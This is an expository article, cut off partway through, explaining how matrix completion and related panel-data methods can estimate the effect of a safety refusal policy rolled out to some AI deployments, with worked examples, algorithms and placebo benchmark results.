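# Estimating the effect of a safety policy across AI deployments by matrix completion, and when it fails

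## What is being estimated, and the terms needed

Matrix completion is a family of statistical methods for filling in the missing entries of a table, assuming that a few shared patterns account for most of its contents. Economists use it to estimate the effects of policies that reach some places and not others. A developer could use it in the same way after changing the safety rules of some of its AI systems but not others. Suppose the developer puts a stricter refusal policy on a group of its chatbots, and the rate of harmful answers falls over the next few weeks. To estimate the policy's effect, the developer needs to know how much the rate would have fallen without it. The rate might also have fallen because the underlying model was updated that month, a popular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) stopped circulating, or a school holiday changed who was using the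 product.

Background changes of this sort can be large. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on a live design platform that switched to a newer model partway through. In the control arm, which never received the method being tested, the rate of server exceptions fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. A team that had shipped a reliability fix in the same week and compared error rates before and after would have credited the fix with removing three quarters of the errors. The drop doesn't measure the new model's effect either, because traffic and season also changed. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) lists similar problems for the launch of any language model. Marketing, press coverage and seasonal demand all change at the same time, and a launch that reaches everyone on one day leaves no comparison group.

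### The rollout and its missing cells

Suppose a developer has 50 deployments. A deployment is one AI system as offered in one place, such as a product, region or customer account. Each week for 50 weeks, the developer records the number of harmful answers per 1,000 conversations in each deployment. These records form a panel, which is a table of 2,500 cells with deployments as rows and weeks as columns. After week 40, ten deployments adopt the new refusal policy and keep it to the end. A control deployment in a given week is one that has not adopted the policy by then, so there are 40 from week 41 onwards.

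The numbers are invented, but partial rollouts do happen. The production guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) keeps a separate policy for each deployed agent. A new policy first runs on sampled traffic without changing what users see, then goes through a limited rollout before it becomes the active policy.

Each cell of the panel has two potential outcomes. For deployment $i$ in week $t$, $Y_{it}(0)$ is the rate of harmful answers it would show without the policy, and $Y_{it}(1)$ is the rate with it. The developer observes only one of them. In 2,400 cells, that is the untreated outcome, $Y_{it}(0)$. In the other 100 (ten deployments for ten weeks), the policy is in force and the developer observes $Y_{it}(1)$ instead, so the table of untreated outcomes is missing 4% of its entries.

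The quantity to estimate is the effect on the treated, which is the average gap between the observed and the untreated outcome over those 100 cells:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{(i,t)\in\mathcal{M}} \big[\,Y_{it} - Y_{it}(0)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of missing cells and $Y_{it}$ is the rate the developer recorded. The first term in the bracket is in the logs, so the only difficulty is estimating the second.

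Another possible target is the average effect over all 2,500 cells. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, explain that the literature mostly avoids this target because estimates of it are considerably less precise when only a small fraction of cells is treated. They are less precise because they also require estimating what the policy would have done in the thousands of untreated cells. The average effect over treated cells, however, describes only the ten deployments that adopted the policy. If those ten are consumer chatbots, it may be a poor guide to the policy's effect on an internal coding assistant.

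$\tau$ also averages the policy's effect over time. Users may learn to rephrase their requests, so a policy that works well in week 41 might work less well by week 50.

Writing only two outcomes per cell assumes that a deployment's outcome depends on its own policy and not on other deployments' policies (no interference), and that the outcome does not respond to a policy before that policy takes effect (no anticipation). Arkhangelsky and Imbens call no interference a strong assumption that many applications may violate.

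In the running example, the missing cells form a block pattern, which means they fill a rectangle in the lower right corner of the table when the adopting deployments are sorted to the bottom. If five of the ten had adopted after week 30 and the other five after week 40, the 150 missing cells would form a staggered pattern, with a step in the edge of the region. An analyst can learn more from a staggered pattern about how an effect grows or fades, because in week 45 some deployments have had the policy for fifteen weeks and others for five. In a block pattern, all treated deployments have had the policy for the same length of time in any given week, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy's age from whatever else was happening that week.

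### Difference-in-differences

The standard way to fill the hole uses the control deployments to measure the background change. Suppose the averages, in harmful answers per 1,000 conversations, come out like this:

| | Weeks 1–40 | Weeks 41–50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten adopting deployments | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Forty control deployments | 10 | 8 | −2 |

A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole fall of 5 to the policy. Difference-in-differences subtracts the fall of 2 that the control deployments had without any policy, which leaves an effect of −3. This is the same as filling in 10 as the average untreated outcome of the adopting deployments, which is their old level of 12 minus the control deployments' fall of 2.

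This is right if the adopting deployments would have moved in parallel with the control deployments. They may start from a different level, but the change from one week to the next has to be the same on average. The usual model behind this assumption of parallel trends is

$$Y_{it}(0) = \alpha_i + \beta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

with a fixed level $\alpha_i$ for each deployment, a shift $\beta_t$ that hits all deployments equally in week $t$, and noise $\varepsilon_{it}$ that is unrelated to who gets the policy. Arkhangelsky and Imbens think parallel trends are unlikely to hold over any long period for a large number of units, and they recommend against the routine use of this estimator, popular as it is.

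It's easy to see how the assumption could fail for chatbots. Let $v_t$ measure how widely a certain jailbreak circulates in week $t$, and let $u_i$ be the number of extra harmful answers that each unit of circulation produces in deployment $i$. A general consumer chatbot might have $u_i = 2$ and a narrow customer-service bot $u_i = 1$. If the developer sensibly gives the new policy to its most exposed products first, the adopting deployments all have the higher number. Now the jailbreak fades, from an average circulation of 3 in the first forty weeks to 1 in the last ten. The adopting deployments lose 4 harmful answers per 1,000 from this alone, and the control deployments lose 2. In general the error in difference-in-differences is

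$$(\bar u_{\text{adopting}} - \bar u_{\text{control}})\,(\bar v_{\text{after}} - \bar v_{\text{before}})$$

which here is $(2-1)\times(1-3) = -2$. The true untreated average was 8 and the policy prevented one harmful answer per 1,000. Difference-in-differences reports three. Adding more control deployments of the less exposed kind would not help at all, because the error comes from a difference in exposure and more data only measures that difference more exactly.

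### Factors, loadings and rank

The jailbreak in this example is a factor, which is a pattern over time that many deployments share. Each deployment responds to it with its own strength, $u_i$, called its loading on that factor. In a factor model, the systematic part of every untreated outcome is the sum of a few products, each a loading times a factor.

Difference-in-differences turns out to be a restricted factor model. Take three deployments with levels 4, 6 and 9, and three weeks with shifts 0, 1 and 3. The table of sums is

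$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 5 & 7\\ 6 & 7 & 9\\ 9 & 10 & 12\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\6\\9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each term on the right is one column of loadings times one row of factor values. In the first term, the factor is constant across weeks and the loadings are the deployments' own levels. In the second, the factor is the weekly shift and every deployment has a loading of 1. The same split works for a table of any size, and Athey, Bayati and colleagues write unit and period effects this way in *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models* (2017).

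The rank of a table is the number of such products needed to reproduce it exactly. A table of deployment effects plus week effects therefore has rank at most 2, however many rows and columns it has. If all deployments had the same level, the rows would be identical and one product would be enough. Adding the jailbreak brings the rank to at most 3. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) gives a formula of this kind, from work by Callaway and Karami, which adds a unit effect and a period effect to the products of loadings and factors.

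The general model drops the demand that one factor be flat and that another have equal loadings. With $R$ factors,

$$Y_{it}(0) = L_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad L_{it} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir}\,v_{tr}$$

or, for the table as a whole, $\mathbf{Y}(0) = \mathbf{L} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ with $\mathbf{L}$ of low rank. Low rank is what makes the hole fillable in principle. A treated deployment's first forty weeks carry information about its loadings, the control deployments carry information about the factors in weeks 41 to 50, and the product of the two predicts the missing cell. In the jailbreak example, a method that had worked out that the adopting deployments respond twice as strongly, and that circulation had dropped to 1, would fill in 8 where difference-in-differences fills in 10.

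Which deployments get the policy can depend on the loadings, an advantage over assuming parallel trends, but must not depend on the noise. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) states the condition in these terms.

The analyst doesn't need to know what the factors represent. Athey and colleagues say that matrix completion is meant to estimate the missing entries, not to recover the loadings and factors. Doubling all the loadings on a factor and halving the factor leaves every product unchanged, and several factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that give the same table. An analyst who finds a factor that falls after week 40 therefore has no basis for calling it "the jailbreak".

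### Singular values and the nuclear norm

Rank is a whole number, and it describes real data poorly because the recorded table contains noise. If a deployment has 2,000 conversations in a week, its harmful-answer rate will vary by chance. This noise follows no shared pattern, so a noisy 50-by-50 table will nearly always have the full rank of 50. The low-rank assumption is about $\mathbf{L}$, which nobody observes. A more useful measure would show how much of a table each pattern accounts for.

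Singular values give that. Any table splits into layers,

$$\mathbf{L} = \sigma_1 \mathbf{s}_1\mathbf{r}_1^\top + \sigma_2 \mathbf{s}_2\mathbf{r}_2^\top + \cdots$$

where each layer is again a column times a row. The columns and rows all have length one (their squared entries sum to one), and no column overlaps with another column, nor any row with another row, in the sense that their products sum to zero. With the lengths fixed, the size of each layer has nowhere to go except into the number in front. Those numbers $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0$ are the singular values, and the rank is the count of those above zero. A 50-by-50 table with a 3 in every cell has one singular value of 150 and forty-nine zeros. In a typical noisy panel with a few strong factors, one would hope to see a few large values followed by a long tail of small ones.

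The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values:

$$\|\mathbf{L}\|_* = \sum_k \sigma_k$$

The nuclear norm serves as a computable stand-in for rank. For example, take two tables whose squared entries each sum to 25. One has singular values 5 and 0, so its rank is 1 and its nuclear norm is 5. The other has singular values 4 and 3, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 7. For a given overall size, a table concentrated in fewer patterns has a smaller nuclear norm. The match is loose, since doubling every entry doubles the nuclear norm but leaves the rank unchanged. Athey and colleagues penalise the nuclear norm because finding the lowest-rank table that fits a large panel with an irregular pattern of missing entries is computationally infeasible.

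### The whole policy or one feature of it

A "stricter refusal rule" usually makes several changes at once. It may lower the threshold for refusing, add a line about support services, lengthen the answers and alter the tone. The effect on the treated is the combined effect of these changes. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes this kind of policy effect from a feature effect in experiments where people talk to an AI system. The policy effect compares outcomes under two sets of rules for generating messages. The feature effect compares outcomes at different levels of a single attribute of the conversation, such as its civility. For example, a chatbot instructed to be civil may also seem more expert and draw people into longer conversations. If it changes attitudes, civility may not be the reason, even with perfect random assignment.

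A safety team can use the policy effect to decide whether to extend the same package to more deployments, but it can't assume that the refusal threshold alone would have the same effect. Separating the effects of the parts would mean varying them independently. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) considers an experiment that does this with many features of AI-generated content, and points out that it would need a very large sample to account for interactions between the features. Ten treated deployments are far too few, and no method of filling in the missing outcomes changes that.

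### Published work

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that applies matrix completion to a safety policy across many AI deployments. The method is widely used elsewhere. *The heterogeneous causal effects of the EU's Cohesion Fund* (2025) uses the matrix completion estimator of Athey and colleagues to evaluate European regional spending. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) treats the estimation of treatment effects in panel data as a matrix completion problem and presents an AI model trained to solve it. Its causal tests use cigarette sales, labour-market figures and data built on the economy of Kansas.

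The closest AI study is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which examines whether users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. Language models answer with some randomness, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, and Kireyev compares what users did next. The data are public conversation logs covering 15 deployed models. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data for a precise estimate, refused users were significantly less likely to send another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six show no distinguishable effect. The study estimates an effect on the treated, here the conversations that met a refusal, but it uses matching and weighting rather than matrix completion. It also measures engagement, and its treatment is a single refusal, whereas a safety team would want the effect of a refusal policy.

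Kireyev also gives two reasons a developer might want an observational method. A proper randomised test of a refusal policy requires deliberately answering risky prompts that the policy would have refused, and a company that rents its model through someone else's interface usually can't adjust the refusals.

Two pieces of related work use synthetic control, a method similar to matrix completion that predicts a treated unit's outcome without treatment from a weighted average of untreated units. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) evaluates the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law, with sections of online forums as the units. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *Product Experimentation with Synthetic Control* evaluates a model upgrade across customer workspaces, but it uses simulated data and has no safety outcome.

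Suitable data may be as scarce as suitable studies. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) has safety ratings for 14,420 real health conversations, broken down by country and by the model version that answered. Ratings like these are the right sort of outcome for a panel, but the paper covers only four countries and five versions of the main model line. A table with four rows has rank at most 4 whatever its entries, so finding that it has "low rank" would mean very little.

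## How matrix completion estimates the missing outcomes

In the running example the developer has 2,400 observed untreated outcomes and needs the other 100. The approach of Athey and colleagues, published in its final form in 2021, is to find a complete table that fits the observed cells closely and has a small nuclear norm:

$$\min_{\mathbf{L},\,\alpha,\,\beta}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{(i,t)\in\mathcal{O}}\big(Y_{it}-L_{it}-\alpha_i-\beta_t\big)^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{L}\|_*$$

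Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observed untreated cells and $|\mathcal{O}|$ is their number, 2,400. As in difference-in-differences, each deployment has a level $\alpha_i$ and each week has a shift $\beta_t$, both unpenalized. $\mathbf{L}$ now covers only what the levels and shifts don't account for, such as a jailbreak that affects some deployments more than others. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a larger nuclear norm relative to a worse fit.

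The estimate of a missing outcome is $\hat L_{it}+\hat\alpha_i+\hat\beta_t$. The estimated effect on the treated is the average, over the 100 treated cells, of the recorded outcome minus this estimate. The fitting does not use the recorded outcomes in those cells.

### Why the penalty is on the nuclear norm

Without a penalty, the formula doesn't determine the missing outcomes. If an analyst copied every observed cell into $\mathbf{L}$, the error would be zero whatever numbers were in the missing cells, because the sum leaves those cells out.

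The most familiar penalty in statistics is squared size, here the sum of the squared entries of $\mathbf{L}$, but it doesn't work either. The entry for a missing cell would appear only in the penalty, so minimizing the formula would set it to zero whatever the rest of the table looks like. If $\mathbf{L}$ had to account for the whole outcome, the developer would conclude that its refusal policy had caused every harmful answer after week 40.

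The nuclear norm depends on how cells relate to each other. For example, a table of two deployments over two weeks might have a 2 in each of its three observed cells. Leaving out $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for now, the table's nuclear norm is 4 if the missing cell is 2, about 4.5 if it is 0, and 5 if it is 3. The norm is smallest when the missing cell continues the pattern in the observed cells.

Minimising the nuclear norm doesn't always recover the missing value. Suppose one deployment goes from 1 to 2, and a second starts at 2 and is then missing. If both follow the same doubling pattern, the missing value is 4, and the completed table has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 5. Filling the gap with 1 instead raises the rank to 2 but lowers the nuclear norm to 4. Because the nuclear norm penalises large entries as well as extra patterns, the estimate for a missing cell can be far too low when its true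 value is larger than its neighbours. A developer that applies a policy to its most exposed products just before a jailbreak spreads will have missing cells of this kind.

Matrix completion methods use the nuclear norm anyway because it is convex, so a search that can find no small improvement has found the best solution overall. *Accelerated and Inexact Soft-Impute for Large-Scale Matrix and Tensor Completion* (2017) describes it as the tightest convex lower bound of the rank (strictly, this holds for tables whose singular values are at most one). The LASSO is a closely parallel form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. *Eigenvector Spatial Filters Nuclear Norm Matrix Completion with Application to Air Quality* (2026) uses the same geometric argument as for the LASSO to explain why penalising the sum of the singular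 values tends to lower the rank.

### The algorithm

For a given $\lambda$, an algorithm called Soft-Impute computes the estimate. Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani set it out in *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices* (2009). Without the levels and shifts, the steps are:

1. Fill the missing cells with zeros.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the filled table, which splits it into layers with one singular value each.
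3. Subtract the threshold $\lambda|\mathcal{O}|/2$ from every singular value, replace any negative result with zero, and rebuild the table.
4. Put the recorded outcomes back in the observed cells and keep the rebuilt values in the missing ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the missing cells stop changing.

If the filled table has singular values 10, 3 and 1 and the threshold is 2, they become 8, 1 and 0. The third layer disappears, so the rank falls from 3 to 2, and the nuclear norm falls from 14 to 9. The two remaining layers keep their shape but shrink, the stronger by a fifth and the weaker by two thirds.

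Soft-Impute subtracts from all the singular values, even though the aim is to remove the small ones, because subtraction exactly solves the penalised problem for a table with no gaps. *Imputation and low-rank estimation with Missing Not At Random data* (2018) derives Soft-Impute as a case of the proximal gradient method, which alternates between a step that reduces the squared error and a step that handles the penalty exactly. Other penalties shrink the large layers less but are not convex. *Accelerated and Inexact Soft-Impute* reports that two of them, the truncated nuclear norm and the log-sum penalty, perform better in practice than the nuclear norm.

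In the table with three 2s and a threshold of 1, the estimate for the missing cell starts at 0, rises to 0.45, 0.76 and 0.87 over the first three rounds, and settles at 0.95. The right answer is surely 2, and a smaller threshold would bring the estimate closer. But in a noisy table, a smaller threshold also lets more noise into the estimate.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Soft-Impute can handle the entire Netflix data set of film ratings, which is far larger than a panel of 50 deployments.

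### Levels and weekly shifts

The shrinkage in that example is the main reason for leaving $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unpenalised. Once they are in the formula, a level of 2 for both deployments fits the three observed cells perfectly with $\mathbf{L}=0$, and the missing cell comes out as 2. In the other small table, with entries 1, 2 and 2, the levels and shifts again fit perfectly and the missing cell comes out as 3, which is better than 1 but still short of 4. This is also the difference-in-differences answer. In a table this small the estimator always matches difference-in-differences, because levels and shifts can fit any three cells without any penalty.

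Suppose the table covers 50 deployments over 50 weeks, and every cell is near 10 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations. The first singular value is then about 500. If each rate comes from 2,000 conversations, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 2.2, and a 50-by-50 table of such noise has a largest singular value of about 31. A threshold of 31 would remove nearly all of the noise. If the levels were inside $\mathbf{L}$, the same threshold would also cut the first singular value from 500 to 469 and lower a typical cell from 10 to about 9.4. The missing cells would fall further, since step 4 never resets them. The true effect in the jailbreak example was one harmful answer per 1,000, so a bias of 0.6 or more would be serious.

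Athey and colleagues keep $\alpha$ and $\beta$ out of $\mathbf{L}$, although both have low rank, because this greatly improves the imputations in practice. One reason is that most cells are observed in panels used for causal questions, so the data determine the levels and shifts accurately. The analyst re-estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after each round of shrinkage and subtracts them from the observed cells before the next round.

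The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of when matrix completion can improve on difference-in-differences. Suppose the jailbreak has the same loadings and average circulation as before, but its circulation also varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1. The levels and shifts absorb most of this. The remainder, which $\mathbf{L}$ has to capture, has a singular value of about 26, below the noise at 31. A penalty strong enough to remove the noise would also remove the jailbreak, and the estimate would go back to three prevented harmful answers per 1,000 when the truth is one. With 20,000 conversations per cell, the noise falls to about 10, and roughly three fifths of the jailbreak pattern would survive the shrinkage. The number of conversations per cell can therefore matter as much as the number of deployments.

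### Choosing the penalty

The analyst chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means hiding some of the observed cells and testing how well each value of $\lambda$ predicts them. Athey and colleagues suggest drawing five random subsets of the observed cells, each keeping a share of them equal to the share of the whole table that is observed. In the running example that share is 96%, so each subset keeps 2,304 of the 2,400 observed cells and hides 96. For each subset, the analyst runs the algorithm over a decreasing list of $\lambda$ values, starting each run from the previous solution to save time. The analyst then picks the $\lambda$ with the lowest squared error on the hidden cells, averaged over the five subsets.

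The largest $\lambda$ on the list makes $\mathbf{L}$ zero, and in a block pattern the estimate then equals the difference-in-differences estimate. With the smallest values, $\mathbf{L}$ starts to reproduce the noise in the observed cells. Cross-validation therefore uses the data to choose how far to move away from parallel trends. However, the hidden cells are scattered across the table, while the missing outcomes form a block, so a $\lambda$ that predicts the hidden cells well may predict the missing block badly.

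*Data-driven model selection within the matrix completion method for causal panel data* (2024) explains that users of factor models assume, bound or estimate the number of factors, while users of matrix completion choose a penalty, and the rank follows from it. Arkhangelsky and Imbens consider the need to tune this penalty a disadvantage relative to difference-in-differences, which has nothing to tune. One way to avoid tuning is to let the penalty $\lambda$ go to zero, a limit that Moon and Weidner study in *Nuclear Norm Regularized Estimation of Panel Regression Models* (2018). According to Arkhangelsky and Imbens, the resulting estimator is consistent (it approaches the truth as the panel grows) under fairly weak assumptions, but it can converge more slowly.

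### Known characteristics and the order of weeks

A developer can put some of what it knows about its deployments directly into the model. Athey and colleagues extend the formula to include characteristics of a unit, a period, or a single cell. The version of the underlying AI model would be a characteristic of a cell, since different deployments may update in different weeks. If the version is included, $\mathbf{L}$ would not have to include the update schedule, which may not have low rank. The extension adds a second penalty, on the coefficients that link unit characteristics to period characteristics, and cross-validation has to choose the weight of that penalty too.

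The basic estimator does not use the order of the weeks. Shuffling the columns of the panel would only reorder the estimates, apart from changes caused by the random choice of cells in cross-validation. Athey and colleagues call this a drawback because errors in neighbouring periods are likely to be correlated. They sketch a fix that weights the squared errors by an estimate of this correlation.

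### Other estimators as restricted versions

The nuclear norm can also be written in terms of loadings and factors:

$$\|\mathbf{L}\|_*=\min_{\mathbf{L}=\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top}\;\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i,r}u_{ir}^2+\sum_{t,r}v_{tr}^2\Big)$$

The minimum is over every way of splitting $\mathbf{L}$ into loadings $u_{ir}$ and factors $v_{tr}$. Squared size therefore works as a penalty if it applies to the loadings and factors instead of the entries of the table. A missing cell has the same loadings as the rest of its row and the same factors as the rest of its column, and the observed cells in that row and column determine both.

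Athey and colleagues use this form to show that several well-known estimators minimise the same squared error on the observed cells. Their result is for a table with one missing cell, in the last row and last column. The estimators differ in what they fix in advance:

| Method | Loadings | Factors | Restriction or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | None | None | Only $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_t$ |
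| Regression on past outcomes | Each deployment's own earlier outcomes | Estimated for the last week | Loadings fixed in advance |
| Synthetic control | Estimated weights on the control deployments | The control deployments' outcomes | Factors fixed in advance; weights are non-negative and sum to one |
| Matrix completion | Estimated | Estimated | Penalty on the squared size of both |

Regression on past outcomes uses the control deployments to estimate how outcomes in week 41 depend on those in weeks 1 to 40, then applies that relation to the treated deployment. This assumes that patterns over time are the same across deployments. Synthetic control uses weeks 1 to 40 to estimate how the treated deployment's outcomes relate to those of the controls, then applies that relation in week 41. This assumes that patterns across deployments are stable over time. Both assumptions are plausible for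 chatbots, but both could fail. For example, a model update that changes how a product responds to jailbreaks would break the second assumption.

In their plain forms, the two regressions also need tables of different shapes. Regression on past outcomes needs more deployments than weeks, and regressing the treated deployment on the controls needs more weeks than deployments. The running example has 40 control deployments and 40 weeks before the policy, so with an intercept each regression would have 41 coefficients to estimate from 40 data points. Either one needs restrictions or a penalty. They are also closer than they look. Arkhangelsky and Imbens cite a result that the two give identical predictions once the analyst drops the intercepts and the restrictions on the weights. (Where several sets of coefficients fit equally well, the result takes the smallest.)

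Economists call a factor model of this kind interactive fixed effects. It has the same form, but with the number of factors $R$ fixed and no penalty. Athey and colleagues describe a version by Xu (2017) for block patterns, which first estimates the factors from the control deployments, then estimates the treated deployments' loadings from the weeks before the policy. Having no penalty avoids shrinking real factors, but the first step doesn't use the treated deployments' early weeks. The method also becomes computationally unattractive when the missing cells have a more complex pattern, as when deployments adopt the policy at many different dates.

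### Placebo tests on cigarette sales and stock returns

A placebo test is one way to find out which of these works best. The analyst takes a panel where nobody received the treatment, pretends that some cells did, hides their outcomes, and compares the estimates with the hidden values. The true effect is zero, so any estimated effect is an error. The tests below all use panels of economic outcomes, not data from AI systems.

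The first test in Athey and colleagues uses cigarette sales in 38 US states over 31 years. The data come from a study of California's tobacco control programme, with California removed because it was actually treated. Randomly chosen states adopt an imaginary policy, all in the same year in one design and at different dates in the other. The test compares matrix completion with difference-in-differences, synthetic control, and penalised versions of the two regressions.

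With simultaneous adoption, difference-in-differences generally does poorly, which suggests that the states' sales did not move in parallel. The penalised regression on control states does best when there are few years before adoption, and every method except difference-in-differences does well when there are many. Matrix completion clearly outperforms the other methods only in the staggered design, where the regression on control states does about as badly as difference-in-differences. Athey and colleagues attribute this to matrix completion's additional use of the treated states' data from before they adopted.

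The second test varies the shape of the table. Athey and colleagues draw tables of 4,900 cells each from the daily returns of 2,453 stocks. The shapes range from 490 stocks over 10 days to 10 stocks over 490 days. In each table they hide the second half of the days for a random half of the stocks, so a quarter of the cells are missing in a block. They repeat this 50 times for each shape. Regression on control stocks does poorly when there are few days, and regression on past returns does poorly when there are few stocks. Matrix completion matches the better of the two at both extremes and has lower error than either when the table is roughly square.

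The fitted tables have ranks between 4 and 12. That is low for a panel of 70 stocks over 70 days, where the rank could be as high as 70, but much less notable for the most elongated panels, where the rank cannot exceed 10. Matrix completion outperformed the two regressions when the table was nearly square, as it would be for a developer with 50 deployments and a year of weekly data.

A later test by some of the same researchers is less favourable to matrix completion. In *Ensemble Methods for Causal Effects in Panel Data Settings*, Athey, Bayati and colleagues (2019) predicted one hidden cell at a time in panels of economic output for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. With 100 quarters of data, matrix completion had an average error of 0.04, against 0.16 for regression on the other states and 0.15 for regression on past quarters. With only 10 quarters, its error was 0.75, against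 0.48 for regression on the other states. For growth rates over 100 quarters, the three methods had almost the same error. An average of all three, weighted by cross-validation, usually did about as well as the best single method or better. A developer that is unsure which method suits its panel could use the same kind of average.

Synthetic difference-in-differences is a stronger alternative than any method in these tests. It weights the control units and the earlier periods so that the weighted comparison resembles the treated units and the treated periods, then applies difference-in-differences with those weights. Arkhangelsky and Imbens report that it typically had lower error than matrix completion, synthetic control and ordinary difference-in-differences in simulations based on state and country panels.

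### MatrixFormer

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network that fills in a table in a single pass. Its developers trained it on more than a million artificial tables with varied low-rank and higher-rank structures and patterns of missing cells. For each missing cell, it produces a probability distribution whose mean is the estimate. The user doesn't choose $\lambda$ or fit anything, because the network's 78 million parameters stay fixed.

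The paper tests the method on 3,000 placebo panels from three sources. The first is the Current Population Survey (CPS), a US labour-market survey, with wages, hours and unemployment in 50 states over 40 years. Up to ten states are treated for the last ten years, so these panels are close in shape to the running example. The second is based on state output around a 2012 tax cut in Kansas, with one treated state. The third is the cigarette data, with either 8 states adopting together or 35 adopting at different dates. In the table below, "cell error" is the root-mean-square error over the hidden cells, and "effect error" is the average absolute error in the estimated effect. The CPS figures are averages over nine designs.

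| Benchmark | Measure | MatrixFormer | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Soft-Impute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Cell error | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.548 |
| | Effect error | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| Kansas | Cell error | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.059 |
| | Effect error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| Cigarettes, simultaneous | Cell error | 10.22 | 10.00 | 14.40 |
| | Effect error | 2.73 | 2.66 | 4.07 |
| Cigarettes, staggered | Cell error | 13.19 | 16.13 | 18.55 |
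| | Effect error | 3.08 | 5.71 | 5.24 |

MatrixFormer has the lowest overall error on each of the three benchmarks, but most of the margins are small. The large margin is for cigarette sales with staggered adoption, where its error in the estimated effect is 3.08 packs per person against 5.71. With simultaneous adoption, the paper finds no clear difference between MatrixFormer and synthetic difference-in-differences. Within the CPS benchmark, MatrixFormer has lower cell error than synthetic difference-in-differences for unemployment but higher cell error for wages. A developer planning a staggered rollout therefore has more reason to try MatrixFormer than one planning a single launch date.

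Soft-Impute does worse than MatrixFormer on every row of the table. It also does worse than synthetic difference-in-differences on every row except the last, the effect error for staggered cigarette sales. The paper describes Soft-Impute only as low-rank completion by repeated shrinkage, so its errors may not reflect how well Athey and colleagues' estimator would do with unpenalised levels and shifts.

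The CPS and Kansas panels also favour low-rank methods, because both are simulated from factor models fitted to the real data, with four factors for the CPS and three for Kansas in addition to state and period effects. Their outcomes are therefore low rank plus noise by construction. Only the cigarette panels contain real outcomes, and there the errors of all the methods are much larger relative to what a developer would want to detect. Average sales in such data are on the order of a hundred packs per person a year, so an error of 3 packs in the estimated effect is about 3% of average sales.

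MatrixFormer's estimates also depend on whether the units are entered as rows or columns. Swapping rows and columns does not affect the nuclear norm estimator, because it leaves every singular value unchanged. With MatrixFormer, switching from the standard orientation, with units as rows, to weeks as rows raises the effect error on the cigarette benchmark from 2.90 to 4.25. Averaging the two orientations lowers the cell error on that benchmark but gives an effect error of 3.11, slightly worse than the standard orientation alone.

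## Recovery when the missing outcomes are scattered at random

The errors in those placebo tests come from particular panels, and the errors on a developer's panel may be different. More general theorems give conditions under which the table with the smallest nuclear norm, among those that agree with every observed cell, is exactly the true table. The classical versions assume that the observed cells contain no noise and are scattered at random. The assumption of randomness is a fair first approximation for film ratings, where each user has rated a few scattered films, but a poor one for a policy rollout. The count of unknowns and the idea of coherence are still useful for a rollout.

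### Counting the unknowns

Take the running example of 50 deployments over 50 weeks, and suppose the untreated outcomes have rank 5. Each deployment then has five loadings and each week has five factor values, which makes 500 numbers. Some of these are redundant, because the factors can be mixed without changing the table. Describing the mixing takes 5 × 5 = 25 numbers, so 475 unknowns remain. In general, an $n$-by-$n$ table of rank $r$ has

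$$r(2n-r)$$

free numbers. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, reach the same count from the singular value decomposition. With fewer observed cells than this, infinitely many tables of rank $r$ or less can agree with all of them, wherever the cells are, as Candès and Tao (2009) point out in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*.

The developer has 2,400 observed cells, or about five for each unknown. This count is a very weak test, because it would also allow a rank of 40 (40 × 60 = 2,400), and a 50-row table of that rank has hardly any shared pattern to exploit.

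Candès and Recht show that observing more cells than there are unknowns isn't always enough to recover a table. Their example is a table that is zero everywhere except in one cell, which has rank 1 and only 99 unknowns. An analyst who sees a random 90% of the cells will miss the nonzero cell 10% of the time and see only zeros. No method could then recover the missing value. In a panel of chatbots, the nonzero cell would be an incident that affects one deployment in one week.

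The same problem arises when one row has its own pattern and all the other rows are zero. For example, an internal coding assistant's harmful-answer rate might follow the company's release schedule, while no other deployment's rate does. If a week is missing from that row, data from the other 49 deployments can't help estimate it.

### Coherence

Candès and Recht measure this kind of concentration with a number called coherence. Let $s_{ik}$ be deployment $i$'s entry in the $k$-th column of the singular value decomposition. For each deployment, add up the squares of its $r$ entries. These sums average $r/n$ across deployments, and the coherence is the largest of them divided by that average:

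$$\mu = \frac{n}{r}\,\max_i \sum_{k=1}^{r} s_{ik}^2$$

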